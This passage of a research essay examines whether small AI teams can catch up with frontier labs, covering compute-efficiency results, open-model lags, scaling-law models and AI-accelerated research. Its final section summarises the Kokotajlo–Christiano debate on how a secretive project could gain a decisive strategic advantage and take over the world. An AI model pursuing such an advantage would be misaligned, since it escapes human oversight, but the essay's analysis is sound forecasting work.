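Mirendil has published more than the others. One of its researchers used AI agents to build a coding model, Mirendil-Base, in three and a half months for less than $10 million, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Mirendil raises $1 billion to automate AI research* (2026). Unlike DeepSeek's figure for V3, this sum includes early experiments and data processing as well as the final training run. It also includes the cost of the agents. They wrote more than 99% of the code, while the researcher decided what to try and which results to trust.

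Mirendil's model has between 100 billion and 500 billion parameters. *硅谷初创公司 Mirendil 证明：大规模预训练不再需要庞大团队* (杨, 2026) reports that the researcher started with an empty code repository and used only public data, without distillation. In Mirendil's own test of how well models predict code they haven't seen, the model came second, behind Moonshot's Kimi K3 and ahead of DeepSeek's V4 Pro. Its error was 0.222 and Kimi's was 0.193, according to 凤凰网's *什么？一个人就能训练大模型，指标还能硬刚K3V4？* (2026), a gap of about 15%.

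A model that predicts code well may still be bad at fixing it, and Mirendil had not yet given Mirendil-Base the later training that would make it a useful assistant. Its Fern model, built from Mirendil-Base, is meant for that. The comparison also covered only models with public parameters. "One researcher" is slightly misleading, because that person could presumably ask for advice from Mirendil's launch team, which had 20 people from leading laboratories. The company's founders had worked on automating research at Anthropic and on mathematical reasoning at Google.

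Still, a few years ago a run like this would have needed dozens of specialists. Agents that handle most of the details reduce the advantage of a large staff. Mirendil concludes that the shortage is moving from skilled people to compute, data and good judgement. This shift only partly helps small teams, because if anyone can use machines to do engineering, whoever has the most computing power will be able to get the most done.

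The larger versions may soon provide a better test. In October the next size up was 80% trained and the largest 19%, and Mirendil said both were improving as expected. If they keep improving at the same rate as they grow, the method works at larger scales too.

Magic has published a more striking result, though the company is older than most neolabs and had raised about $465 million by 2024. Its *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) describes a model that matches the base version of DeepSeek's V4 Pro at predicting private code, but was trained with about a fiftieth of the compute. The training run took around 10^23 operations and cost about half a million dollars. A laboratory with 1,700 H100s could do that much calculation in under two days, while the programmer with eight would need about a year.

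Magic then trained a model with ten times the compute for about $4 million. It beat every open base model in the company's prediction tests. Magic estimates that matching its performance with DeepSeek's methods would cost more than $100 million.

A factor of 50 would be a very large step toward the factor of 1,000 that a small team needs in the earlier example. But the leading companies don't publish their base models, so Magic couldn't compare itself with them directly. Its figures give an indirect comparison with Meta. On private code, Magic's method is 31 times as efficient as Moonshot's older Kimi K2, and Magic estimates that Meta's Muse Spark is 3.3 times as efficient as K2. That would make Magic's method about 9 times as efficient as Meta's, though its advantage over whoever has the best methods is perhaps smaller.

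The gain over V4 Pro also varies with the kind of text, from 21-fold on mathematics papers to 127-fold on worked solutions to mathematics problems. Magic wants a model for programming and AI research, so it put little effort into local news or facts about well-known people. Part of its saving may therefore come from leaving out things that DeepSeek's model had to learn.

Magic says it began with a few big bets, but that most of the gain came from tens of changes to the model, the optimiser, the training objective and the data. Its early attempts to train larger models kept failing, and many tricks that helped tiny models did nothing for big ones. Hanson would expect progress to happen this way, except that one small company made the changes and kept them private. If the result holds up in finished models, a small team may be able to build a large lead in methods without a major breakthrough.

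### First with someone else's model

In early November 2026, the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a well-known open problem about quantum computers. Its research system found the proof on the third day of a run, using a model that Anthropic had not publicly released, according to The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026).

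The conjecture is about low-degree polynomials in many variables, where each variable can take two values and the result always lies between 0 and 1. According to the conjecture, if the result varies noticeably from input to input, at least one variable must have a noticeable influence on it. If this is true, an ordinary computer can imitate a quantum one on most inputs. It reads the most influential variable first, then the most influential of those that remain, and soon has a good estimate of the answer. A quantum computer therefore can't answer yes-or-no questions about typical inputs with exponentially fewer reads than an ordinary one.

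Scott Aaronson, who proposed the conjecture with Andris Ambainis, writes in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026) that experts have read and understood the proof. Lean has also verified it. By any normal standard, Physical Superintelligence was the first to prove the conjecture.

The startup got the proof using a model it had not trained. It chose the problem and built the system that organised the work, which clearly helped, since nobody else had produced a proof. But Anthropic had the ability first and decided who could use the model, and its own researchers could presumably have tried the same problem.

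Other young companies are building on rented models. *Mirendil raises $1 billion Series A five months after launch* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company's research platform, Lor, runs models from Anthropic and OpenAI alongside its own. Noeri's system chooses which model handles each step of a job. According to Dina, Noeri co-founder Yejin Choi told Bloomberg that a small AI which had learned to use other models beat GPT-5 in work for a Stanford microbiology team. Switching between suppliers makes a company less dependent on any one of them, but it still depends on them as a group.

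Suppose a team of five found a way to organise a rented model so that it could run a whole research programme by itself, and this was enough to transform the economy. The team would not need to raise money for a cluster. But it would need the model's supplier to provide far more computing time, and the supplier could copy the idea without building anything new.

In the earlier example of a race, the team had to avoid a leak for nine months while it scaled up. With a rented model, the team might need only two months to scale up and the supplier one, so the team would have to avoid a leak for just one month. If leaks still took 12 months on average, the team would succeed 92% of the time. But the supplier runs the team's work on its own machines and may notice something unusual very soon. If it found out after one month on average, the team's chance would be only 37%.

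The supplier could also end the contest by refusing service. Both Anthropic and OpenAI have long restricted the use of their models to build competing ones, and access to an unreleased model depends on an agreement that the owner can decline to renew. Rules that bind only large companies would still affect a small team that won this way, because all of its work would pass through a large company's data centre. They would not affect a team that ran an open-weight model on its own chips, but that team would start some months behind the leaders.

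## How quickly a small budget catches up with a large one

In 2017 it cost more than $1,000 to train a program that classified 93% of ImageNet's pictures correctly. By 2021 it cost $5. Language models have also become cheaper to train. GPT-3 cost OpenAI at least $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic said it could match GPT-3 for a tenth of the price. A small team can therefore eventually afford what only a large project can afford today. But falling prices help large projects too, so a small team that catches up with where they are now may still not reach transformative AI first.

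### Why cheaper training doesn't remove the leader's advantage

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, use a simple model to describe how a small budget catches up with a large one. A developer spends i on training. The hardware determines how many operations that money buys, f_h(i), and the training method determines the performance those operations produce, p = f_a(f_h(i)). Hardware and training methods both improve over time.

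Progress shifts the whole curve on a graph of performance against spending. This shift produces both the access effect and the performance effect, so progress that lets a small team enter the field also improves the leader's performance.

Suppose an ability would cost $4 billion to train today, and that cost falls by three-quarters every year. A company that spends $1 billion on a training run can train it after one year. A firm with $10 million can do so after a little over four years, and a person with $10,000 after a little over nine. By then the company can buy 100,000 times as much effective compute as the ability requires with its $1 billion.

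If both budgets stay constant, the lag between two contenders is ln R / ln g, where R is the ratio of their budgets and g is the yearly growth factor in what a given sum buys. For the company and the firm, R is 100 and g is 4, so the lag is 3.3 years, however cheap training becomes.

A small team can catch up with a large one if useful performance has a ceiling. For example, programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a company with a million times more compute can hardly do better. But the leader normally reaches the ceiling first, so a ceiling helps a small team match the leader without helping it reach any lower level of performance first.

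In some fields even a tiny advantage is valuable. A trading firm that is slightly faster than its rivals can take most of the profit, and a slightly better legal argument can win the whole case. Pilz and colleagues think leaders could keep dominating such fields even after the performance gap becomes small.

The basic model assumes that budgets stay constant, that everyone gets each improvement at the same time, and that developers can use only models they have trained themselves. The first two assumptions make small teams catch up too quickly in the model. Corporate investment in AI rose thirtyfold between 2013 and 2021, with most of the increase at the largest companies, and OpenAI published the design, data and methods of GPT-2 in 2019 but almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. The third assumption makes small teams catch up too slowly, because in practice they can download an open-weight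 model and avoid most of the cost.

### The argument that "meek" models catch up

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) argue in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* that even a company whose spending grows exponentially will eventually have little advantage over someone who spends the same modest sum every year. They reason that each further increase in compute improves a model by less.

The model uses the scaling law L = A·C^(−α) + L0, where L is the loss, C is effective compute and L0 is the loss that compute can't remove. The values A = 1070, α = 0.155 and L0 = 1.7 come from published measurements. The small developer always spends $1,000, which at the start buys about 10^20 operations and gives a loss 0.85 above L0. Time is counted from about 2017, when $1,000 was enough, in this model, to train a frontier AI system.

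Each year, better hardware gives 1.4 times as many operations per dollar, and better methods make each operation 2.8 times as useful. The small developer's effective compute therefore grows by 1.4 × 2.8, or 3.92 times a year. The leader gets the same improvements and also spends 3.57 times as much each year, so its effective compute grows about 14-fold. After t years the gap in loss is

0.85 × (3.92^(−αt) − 13.99^(−αt)).

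The gap starts at zero because both have the same budget. It grows while the leader's extra money still removes a lot of error, and it shrinks once the leader has little avoidable error left to remove. Setting the derivative to zero gives the time of the peak:

t = ln(ln 13.99 / ln 3.92) / (α · ln 3.57).

If α, which measures how quickly compute reduces the error, is 0.155, the leader's advantage keeps growing for about 3.3 years. An older measurement puts α at 0.057, so the error falls more slowly and the advantage keeps growing for about nine years.

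#### Closer in quality, further behind in time

On the same figures, the small developer falls almost another half-year behind the leader every year. After t years it has 3.92^t times its original effective compute. The leader had that much after s years, where 13.99^s = 3.92^t, so s is about 0.52t and the small developer is about 0.48t years behind. This lag doesn't depend on the exponent α, so it is the same however quickly the returns to compute diminish.

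| Years since equal budgets | Leader's spending on one run | Gap in loss | Small developer's lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3,570 | 0.12 | 0.5 years |
| 3 | $45,000 | 0.20 | 1.4 years |
| 5 | $580,000 | 0.18 | 2.4 years |
| 10 | $336 million | 0.09 | 4.8 years |
| 15 | $195 billion | 0.03 | 7.2 years |

Between the fifth and fifteenth years, the gap in loss shrinks to less than a fifth of its size, while the lag triples. Both models are approaching the same limit, and near it even several years of progress reduce the loss only slightly.

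If transformative AI requires reaching a particular loss, the leader gets there first in this model, and the small developer takes 1.93 times as long. For example, if the leader gets there in year 10, the small developer gets there in year 19, even though its loss was only 0.09 higher than the leader's in year 10.

The leader's spending can't keep growing at this rate, because by year 20 a single training run would cost $113 trillion, about as much as the world produces in a year. Gundlach and colleagues also tried versions in which the growth slows or stops after five years, and found that the gap in loss hardly changes. If the leader's budget stopped growing in year 10, the small developer would still need another nine years to reach the level the leader had reached by then.

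#### Whether a small gap in loss matters

A difference of 0.09 in loss is hard to picture. Gundlach and his colleagues work out how much text an ideal observer would need to tell which of two models predicts human writing better, with a 5% risk of error. The answer is about 2.65 tokens divided by the gap in loss. That comes to 13 tokens when the gap is at its peak and about 80 in year 15. The models do become more alike, but an ideal observer could still tell them apart from a short paragraph. (A person would need more text than that.)

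They also translate loss into scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. The leader's advantage again grows and then shrinks, but it lasts longer if a task requires several correct answers in a row.

A small difference in accuracy per step can become a large difference in success over a long project, and transformative AI would probably have to carry out long projects. Suppose the small developer's model gets 95% of steps right and the leader's gets 99%. On a task of 50 steps with no chance to correct a mistake, the small developer's model succeeds 8% of the time and the leader's 61%. Real models can often notice and repair mistakes, which would narrow the difference.

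Gundlach and his colleagues have two main doubts about their own argument. The first is that it may not hold for new training methods. Their scaling law describes models that learn to predict a fixed body of human text, and these models must converge because the text contains only so much to learn. Reinforcement learning and text written by AI can teach a model things that nobody has written down, so models trained this way may have no common limit, or a very distant one. This doubt is serious because companies already rely heavily on reinforcement learning.

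Their other doubt is about contests in which a small difference decides who wins, such as a running race. In board games, a player whose compute keeps growing exponentially might pull further ahead of its opponent, at least until both play almost perfectly. Many uses of transformative AI, such as business, war and research, are partly contests of this kind.

The data they collected support only part of the argument. Among models that anyone can pay to use, those costing $0.50 to $1 per million tokens have quickly come closer to the best. But that is the price of running a model that somebody else has trained. When they sorted open models by size, as a rough guide to training compute, the gap to the best model seemed to be constant or growing. They call this evidence inconclusive, though it is consistent with small budgets being enough to use nearly the best AI but not to build it.

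### What compute explained up to March 2025

Thompson is also an author of a study that tries to measure how much of a model's performance comes from compute and how much from its developer's private methods. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, collected the training compute of 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, along with their scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. They then fitted this equation:

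log-odds of the score = constant + 0.79 × log10(compute) + period + developer + remainder.

The log-odds of a score y are ln(y/(1 − y)). Ten times as much compute increases the log-odds by 0.79, which would raise a score from 50% to 69%. The "period" term captures improvements that everyone shares, the "developer" term captures what a company generally does better than others, and the remainder is specific to the individual model.

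The equation lets us express every advantage as an amount of compute. With the same compute and the same developer, models from the last third of the period had log-odds about 0.69 higher than models from the first third. A tenfold increase in compute raises the log-odds by 0.79, so shared progress over those two years had the same effect as multiplying compute by 10^(0.69/0.79), or about 7.5.

Compute mattered far more at the frontier, where Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of performance to it. The best model in the first third of the data was Meta's Llama 2 70B, and the best in the last third was GPT-4.5, which used roughly 5,000 times as much compute. The extra compute explains more than the whole improvement between the two, because GPT-4.5 did worse than expected for an OpenAI model of its size.

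The figure of 5,000 is probably too high. It depends on an outside estimate that GPT-4.5 took about 4 × 10^27 operations to train, eight times Epoch AI's figure for Grok 4, the largest training run Epoch AI knows of. It also starts from Llama 2, although GPT-4 was already available and had used about 26 times as much compute, according to estimates Epoch AI published. If GPT-4.5 used no more compute than Grok 4, the increase since GPT-4 was at most about 24-fold. That still exceeds 7.5-fold, but by much less. When Mertens and his colleagues repeated their analysis without the outside estimates, compute remained the main cause of progress at the frontier.

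Below the frontier, methods made a much larger difference. The compute needed to score 15% (corrected for guessing) fell 50-fold among the main developers, and about 8,000-fold when smaller developers were included. Some developers were up to 61 times as efficient as the small developers used as the baseline.

Efficiency also varied a lot within companies. After allowing for compute, developer and date, a model near the top of the range (the 90th percentile) used its compute 41 times as efficiently as one near the bottom (the 10th). Some of this gap must come from models that specialise in the kind of question on the exam. On a mathematics test, the gap was 186-fold.

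Because of these differences in efficiency, a small team with very good methods could make up for some of its lack of compute. But a team that was 61 times as efficient as the leader and had a thousandth of its compute would still have only about a sixteenth of the leader's effective compute. A company whose own models differ 41-fold in efficiency can also learn from its best ones.

The results cover the period before reasoning models became dominant. The data end in March 2025, and the study leaves out models such as OpenAI's o1 because nobody had good figures for the compute they use while reasoning. When Mertens and his colleagues added ten such models, scale explained somewhat less of the progress at the frontier. Their equation also leaves nearly half of the variation among the 809 models unexplained. The study is good evidence that money bought most of the progress at the top in 2023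 and 2024, but weaker evidence about 2026.

### How far behind open-weight models are

Nobody has directly measured how fast a fixed small budget catches up. The best substitute is the lag of open-weight models, whose makers mostly have much less compute than the leading American companies.

The *Meek Models* figures give a rough estimate of how far a follower lags behind the leader. If the leader's effective compute grows 14-fold a year and the follower always has a tenth as much, the lag is ln 10 / ln 14 years, or about ten and a half months. If methods improve tenfold a year instead of 2.8-fold, which is Epoch AI's best guess, the lag is about seven months.

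Most measured lags are shorter. In May 2026 Epoch AI reported that the lag had averaged four months since the start of the year, on an index that combines many tests. Raschka's December figure for Kimi K3.1 Pro is shorter still, at 93 days. The UK's AI Security Institute tested hacking skills in the summer, and its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

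A 2026 forum study, *How far behind are open models?*, found that open models were four to six months behind on nine tests with public questions and eight to ten months behind on eight tests with private questions.

| Source | What it measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Artificial Analysis' Progress Index, 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
| Epoch AI | Many tests combined, January to May 2026 | 4 months |
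| *How far behind are open models?* | Public tests, 2026 | 4–6 months |
| AISI | Hacking skills, summer 2026 | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI | Hacking skills, October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private tests, 2026 | 8–10 months |

### Why the measurements differ

Much of the difference comes from the tests. A developer can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, or keep adjusting a model until its score goes up. The forum study's two figures suggest that public tests understate the true lag by almost half. The study also suggests that the lag on real work may be longer still, because large companies have more customers and more varied data and care less about test scores.

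The private tests also have flaws that could make the lag look too long. People who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through other companies' servers, where the models sometimes perform slightly worse. OpenAI also paid for one of the private tests and had access to most of its questions.

The measured lag also depends on the rule for deciding when a model has caught up. Epoch AI recalculates its index many times from random samples of the test results, and counts an open model as level with an older closed one if the open model comes out ahead in at least 5% of these recalculations. If it required the open model's actual score to be higher, the average lag would be six months instead of four. Open models were 8 points behind on the index, which is almost seven months of progress at the frontier's recent rate of 14 points a year. The six-month figure therefore seems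 closer to what most people mean by a lag.

Suppose a new open model scores 60 on some test, and no earlier open model had reached even 50. Closed models first reached 50 ten months ago and 60 four months ago. Raschka looks for the first closed model that was at least as good as the new one, so he would report a lag of four months. The forum study measures the lag for each score, so it would record both ten months and four. This difference alone makes the forum study's average lag longer.

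The lag also depends on the date of measurement. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because 29 days had passed without a better open model. Measured at release, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind in 2024, DeepSeek's R1 was 130 and Kimi K3 was 95.

The evidence shows that the lag has been between two and ten months for two years, but it doesn't show a clear trend. According to the forum study, the lag was shortest around the release of R1 in January 2025 and has grown since. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, which uses Artificial Analysis' main index, shows almost the opposite. In its data the lag peaked at 9.8 months with DeepSeek's V3 in December 2024 and then fell to between 2 and 3.5 months by mid-2026. The figure for V3 is open to dispute, because the site matches V3 with Claude 3 Opus, while SemiAnalysis'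 comparison found it about as good as GPT-4o, which had come out only seven months earlier.

According to Epoch AI, Chinese models as a group have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. In May 2026 Amodei said that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous hacking skills. Axios noted that ten weeks later Moonshot released a model that rivalled the best American ones on key tests, and took this as a sign of how quickly a lead can shrink. But those tests were general, and Epoch AI's October estimate of the gap in hacking skills still falls within Amodei's range.

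All these figures measure the age of the frontier that open models have now matched, but a company in the lead wants to know how long its present advantage will last. If the leader is growing faster than its followers, that advantage will last longer than the measured lag. In the *Meek Models* example, the small developer in year 10 matches the frontier of 4.8 years earlier, but it will need another 9.3 years to match the year-10 frontier.

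AISI found that open models had kept up with the rapid progress in hacking skills until February 2026. But it too warns that this doesn't predict whether they will match the much larger jumps that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April.

### What the lags mean for a small team

Unreleased models probably make the true lag longer than any of these figures. If a company uses a model internally for three months before releasing it, a project that matches it three months after release is six months behind. Who is first depends on the best model that exists, released or not.

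Distillation, which means training on a stronger model's outputs, by contrast makes the lag shorter than the follower's own compute would allow. Anson Ho of Epoch AI tentatively estimates that it can cut the compute a developer needs several-fold, though probably not tenfold. If the reduction were fourfold, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute would perform as if it had 40%. Its expected lag would fall from ten and a half months to about four, which is close to the lag Epoch AI measured. The match may be a coincidence, since public tests and copied methods could also explain a short lag.

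A company can make up for having little compute in different ways, but Ho thinks only inventing faster could take it past the frontier. He doubts that such companies do invent faster, because the leaders also have excellent researchers and can run more experiments. A short lag therefore doesn't show that a follower is about to overtake the leaders, since it could stay three months behind forever.

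The companies that make the best open models aren't small. The best American one comes from Amazon. Alibaba, one of China's largest internet companies, makes the Qwen models, and DeepSeek has just raised $15 billion. These companies may have a tenth of a leading company's compute, but they are far larger than a thirty-person lab. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that whether open models keep up in the long run depends more on economics than on ability.

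Training compute alone can be a poor guide to how good a model is. According to Epoch AI, Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 operations to train, GPT-5 about 6.6 × 10^25 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 about 5.8 × 10^24. They score 147, 150 and 148 on Epoch AI's index. Kimi K2.5 matched Grok 4 less than seven months later with about a ninetieth of the compute. Epoch AI calls the compute figures for Grok 4 and GPT-5 speculative, and Grok 4 was probably inefficient for its size. At the price Byrnes's commenter gave, the compute for Kimi K2.5 would cost about $4 million, which a well-funded small team could afford. But that sum doesn't include the experiments Moonshot ran to decide what to train.

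### How fast compute is growing, and what would happen if it slowed

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) shows that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a likely range of fourfold to sixfold. The cost of a frontier training run has risen 3.5-fold a year, and AI chip performance per dollar has risen 49% a year since 2023. These rates are close to those in *Meek Models*, so a fixed budget still falls about 0.46 years further behind the frontier each year.

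The leading companies' computing power has been growing faster than the industry's. OpenAI's grew from the equivalent of about 100,000 H100s at the end of 2023 to 400,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025, roughly quadrupling each year. The world's total tripled in 2025. The capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI, and is now about 1.5 million H100-equivalents.

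The leading AI companies can't keep increasing their compute faster than the world's supply for long. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they started with 20% and quadrupled their compute every year while the world's total tripled, they would have about 80% within five years. After that, their compute could grow only as fast as the world's supply. To sustain fourfold growth, the industry would then have to more than double its spending every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion.

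Growth in the computing power of newly sold AI chips has already slowed, from about sixfold in 2023 to 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they aren't statistically significant and may only reflect a pause between generations of chips.

A slowdown at the frontier would help small teams in one way. If frontier training compute grew 2.5-fold a year instead of fivefold, someone with a fixed budget would fall only 0.27 years further behind each year.

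But a follower whose compute stayed at the same fraction of the leader's would be further behind in time. The lag is the time the leader took to get from the follower's present level to its own, and a slower leader takes longer to cover the same distance. With methods improving 2.8-fold a year, the lags would be as follows:

| Share of the leader's compute | Lag if frontier compute grows 5-fold a year | Lag if it grows 2.5-fold a year |
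|---|---|---|
| A tenth | 10 months | 14 months |
| A thousandth | 2.6 years | 3.5 years |
| One 200,000th | 4.6 years | 6.3 years |

The second row roughly matches the laboratory with 1,700 chips, and the third matches the programmer with eight. Both would catch up sooner than the table shows if they started from an open-weight model, and later if the leaders kept their methods secret. For example, if every improvement reached the small teams a year late, they would be nearly five months further behind at the present rate of growth.

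The same rule applies when a laboratory makes its methods more efficient and keeps the improvement private. If the laboratory with a thousandth of the compute found a method 50 times as efficient as the leader's, its lag would fall from 2.6 years to about 14 months.

A slowdown would help most if some followers could keep growing quickly while the leaders could not. Suppose the leaders' compute grew 2.5-fold each year and a neolab's grew fivefold. A neolab that started with a tenth of the leaders' compute would catch up in a little over three years. Its spending would have to grow more than fiftyfold in that time, so its budget would no longer be small.

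## Whether a lead grows or leaks away

The leading AI companies use their own models to write code, run experiments and suggest what to try next, and they can use a new model before their customers get it. If the model speeds up research, the company gets its next model sooner, and that one speeds up research further. A lead of a few weeks could grow this way even if the company's rivals had equally good researchers and just as many chips.

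### How much AI speeds up AI research

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had an automated research intern, a goal it had set a year earlier. The system can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. OpenAI hopes to have a full automated researcher by March 2028. At Anthropic, Claude now writes more than 90% of the code, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that delegating work to AI already speeds up the company's development, but that AI can't yet design and build its own successor without people.

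Faster work doesn't speed up progress by the same factor, because researchers still have to wait for experiments to finish. Anthropic estimated that doubling its overall rate of progress would take about ten times the productivity gain it observes. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* takes this to mean that researchers would have to work about 40 times as fast, which it considers too high. The essay guesses that five times would be enough, and reads a model by the AI Futures Project as implying about eight.

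Assuming that progress rises as a fixed power of working speed makes these estimates easier to compare. If staff really worked four times as fast, progress would be 1.3 times as fast using the 40-fold figure, 1.6 times using the eightfold figure and 1.8 times using the author's own figure.

A lead grows only if the leader's speedup is larger than its rivals'. Suppose the leader's newest model speeds up its progress by a factor of 1.6, and the slightly older models its rivals use speed up theirs by a factor of 1.4. After a year, the leader has gained less than two months on them. To get much further ahead, it would need a far better research model than anyone else has, or a smaller advantage that lasts for many years.

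### Whether AI can choose good experiments

Besides writing code, researchers have to decide which experiments to run and what to conclude from them. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, tested these decisions separately from coding. They gave 20 AI models eight research problems, such as choosing training text or training a small language model, and had a fixed coding agent run the experiments the models asked for. Each attempt could use one H100 for up to 40 hours. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, and the best human attempt on each problem was the standard.

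Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with compute as this standard, with a 95% range from 1.15 to 4.37. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for a human expert, including pay. The efficiency of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Before that, it took 14 months to double.

Performance has improved more slowly when judged only by a model's final answer, regardless of how much compute the model used. By that measure, it has doubled about every 14.6 months, with no clear acceleration.

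Anyone can rent Opus 5.5, so it doesn't change the ratio between small and large budgets, but an unreleased model gives its owner an advantage. If the three-month doubling also held in real frontier research, a company that used each new model for three months before releasing it would get about twice as much from its experiments as its customers got from theirs. That advantage is somewhat larger than OpenAI's lead over Anthropic in chips at the end of 2025, but far less than a factor of a thousand.

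The trend may well not carry over. Jaffe and Sherburn chose problems with a clear score that a program could check quickly. When they hid the scoring rule on four of the problems, the efficiency of the two models they tested fell by half or more, although four problems are too few to be sure. The multiplier also measures time on a single chip. A model that is twice as efficient reaches the same result in half the time, but it might not reach it with half as many chips, and frontier laboratories run many experiments at once.

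The models also didn't have to choose the problem. Anthropic built a test closer to this, called *TASTE*, in which models pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research. They did worse than human researchers. The comparison was a little unfair, because the researchers agreed well with one another only after discussing their choices, and the models had no such discussion.

Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI model classify 540 of TasteVal's final solutions by how new they were, and the model found no component in any of them that wasn't already in the literature. The best solutions mostly combined or adapted known methods. However, the human experts didn't invent anything in their 40 hours either. So TasteVal is good evidence that AI can do the detailed work that Hanson thinks makes up most progress, but we can learn little from it about who would find a single decisive idea, such as the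 new way of learning that Byrnes expects.

Even so, the result could matter a lot for forecasts. Jaffe and Sherburn put their doubling time into the AI Futures Project's model. In that model, better research judgement can be enough to make each doubling of research speed come sooner than the last. Their doubling time raised the probability of this from 51% to 88% and moved the median date for superintelligence from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation because it assumes that the recent trend continues and that the skills they didn't measure improve just as fast.

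### Whether thinking can replace experiments

A company with a million automated researchers might still have to wait for its chips to finish testing their ideas. How much this would slow it down depends on how well extra thinking can replace experiments. Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to compute, a company uses about σ% more compute per researcher. Research effort F then depends on compute K and labour L as follows, if both count equally:

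F = (0.5·K^((σ−1)/σ) + 0.5·L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1)).

Suppose a company gets 100 times as much thinking but no more compute for experiments:

| σ | Increase in research effort |
|---|---|
| 2.58 | about 35-fold |
| 0.5 | just under twofold |
| 0 | none |

More thinking can raise research effort without limit when σ is above 1, but only up to a fixed ceiling when σ is below 1.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated σ from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay in those years, and the companies used much more of it per employee. These changes imply a σ of 2.58, which means that thinking would replace compute quite easily.

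But the companies' models also grew, which made each experiment on a near-frontier model more expensive. So Whitfill and Wu tried a second version, in which research depends on how many of these experiments a company can afford. This gave a σ of −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. In this version, a σ of zero would mean that extra thinking achieves nothing without extra experiments.

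Neither estimate deserves much confidence. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, and they had to guess how much compute went to research. They assumed it was a third of training compute at every company in every year. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant, and they admit that the second estimate could be badly wrong if the real share changed a lot.

TasteVal offers some more direct evidence. Jaffe and Sherburn made Claude Opus 5.0 think much longer between experiments, and it became about 1.4 times as efficient with experimental compute, though the uncertainty range includes no gain. The longer thinking raised the total cost by 53%. So thinking can probably replace some experiments, but automated thinking also runs on chips. A large project can buy more of both, so it keeps its advantage whatever the value of σ, but a high σ would let its lead grow much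 faster.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, examines whether AI research could keep accelerating with a fixed number of chips and people. He distinguishes the share of research tasks that AI can do from the amount of work it does per unit of compute. Both have to improve quickly. If AI can do only 90% of the tasks, the people doing the other 10% eventually limit the pace of research, however efficient the AI is. If AI can do nearly everything but doesn't get more efficient, the same chips have to cover more and more tasks.

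Tadepalli estimates how many times each kind of improvement doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. This number has to be more than one for progress to keep accelerating, because new ideas get harder to find. His best estimates are 3.45 for the range of tasks and 1.07 for efficiency, both very uncertain. Progress kept accelerating in 49% of his simulations. His model leaves out the compute needed for experiments, so the true chance is lower if experiments are a serious bottleneck.

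### Kokotajlo and Christiano on "the rest of the world combined"

Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that a project wouldn't have to innovate faster than the rest of the world combined to take over the world, a requirement that doubters often cite. A project can use everything that others publish and keep its own discoveries secret. Suppose there are 1,000 public ideas, and the leading project has 50 private ones while each of its nine rivals has 30. The rivals have 270 private ideas between them, but each can use only 1,030 ideas in total, while the leader can use 1,050. If projects with more ideas also find new ones faster, the leader's advantage in ideas keeps growing.

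For the sake of argument, Kokotajlo accepted Paul Christiano's view that the arrival of AI would resemble the industrial revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. He thought that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the world as it had been 30 years earlier. At the faster pace, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would have the same effect. He thought a project could keep its secrets that long, because spies and gossiping employees would not speed up to match. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build a bomb. He put the chance that a single project gains a decisive strategic advantage at 30% or more.

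Christiano objected that companies use public ideas but also pay to use one another's private ones. A project that refuses to sell its technology earns less, buys less compute, and falls behind rivals that trade. He also thought that AI progress owes more to compute, energy, data and other software than to the insights of a few exceptional people. He agreed that a major country could pull ahead and win a war, but he didn't think a company could.

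Kokotajlo answered that investors or a rich parent company can support a project for years, as Google did when DeepMind was losing around a billion dollars a year. More recently, Safe Superintelligence has raised billions without selling anything. But Christiano has been right about the leading projects, which pay for much of their compute with customer revenue.

Another participant, Wei Dai, suggested that a company could sell the use of its technology without revealing how it works, as Google does with its search engine. OpenAI and Anthropic now do this, so a leader can earn money while keeping its secrets. This weakens Christiano's argument about trade, although selling access creates other leaks.

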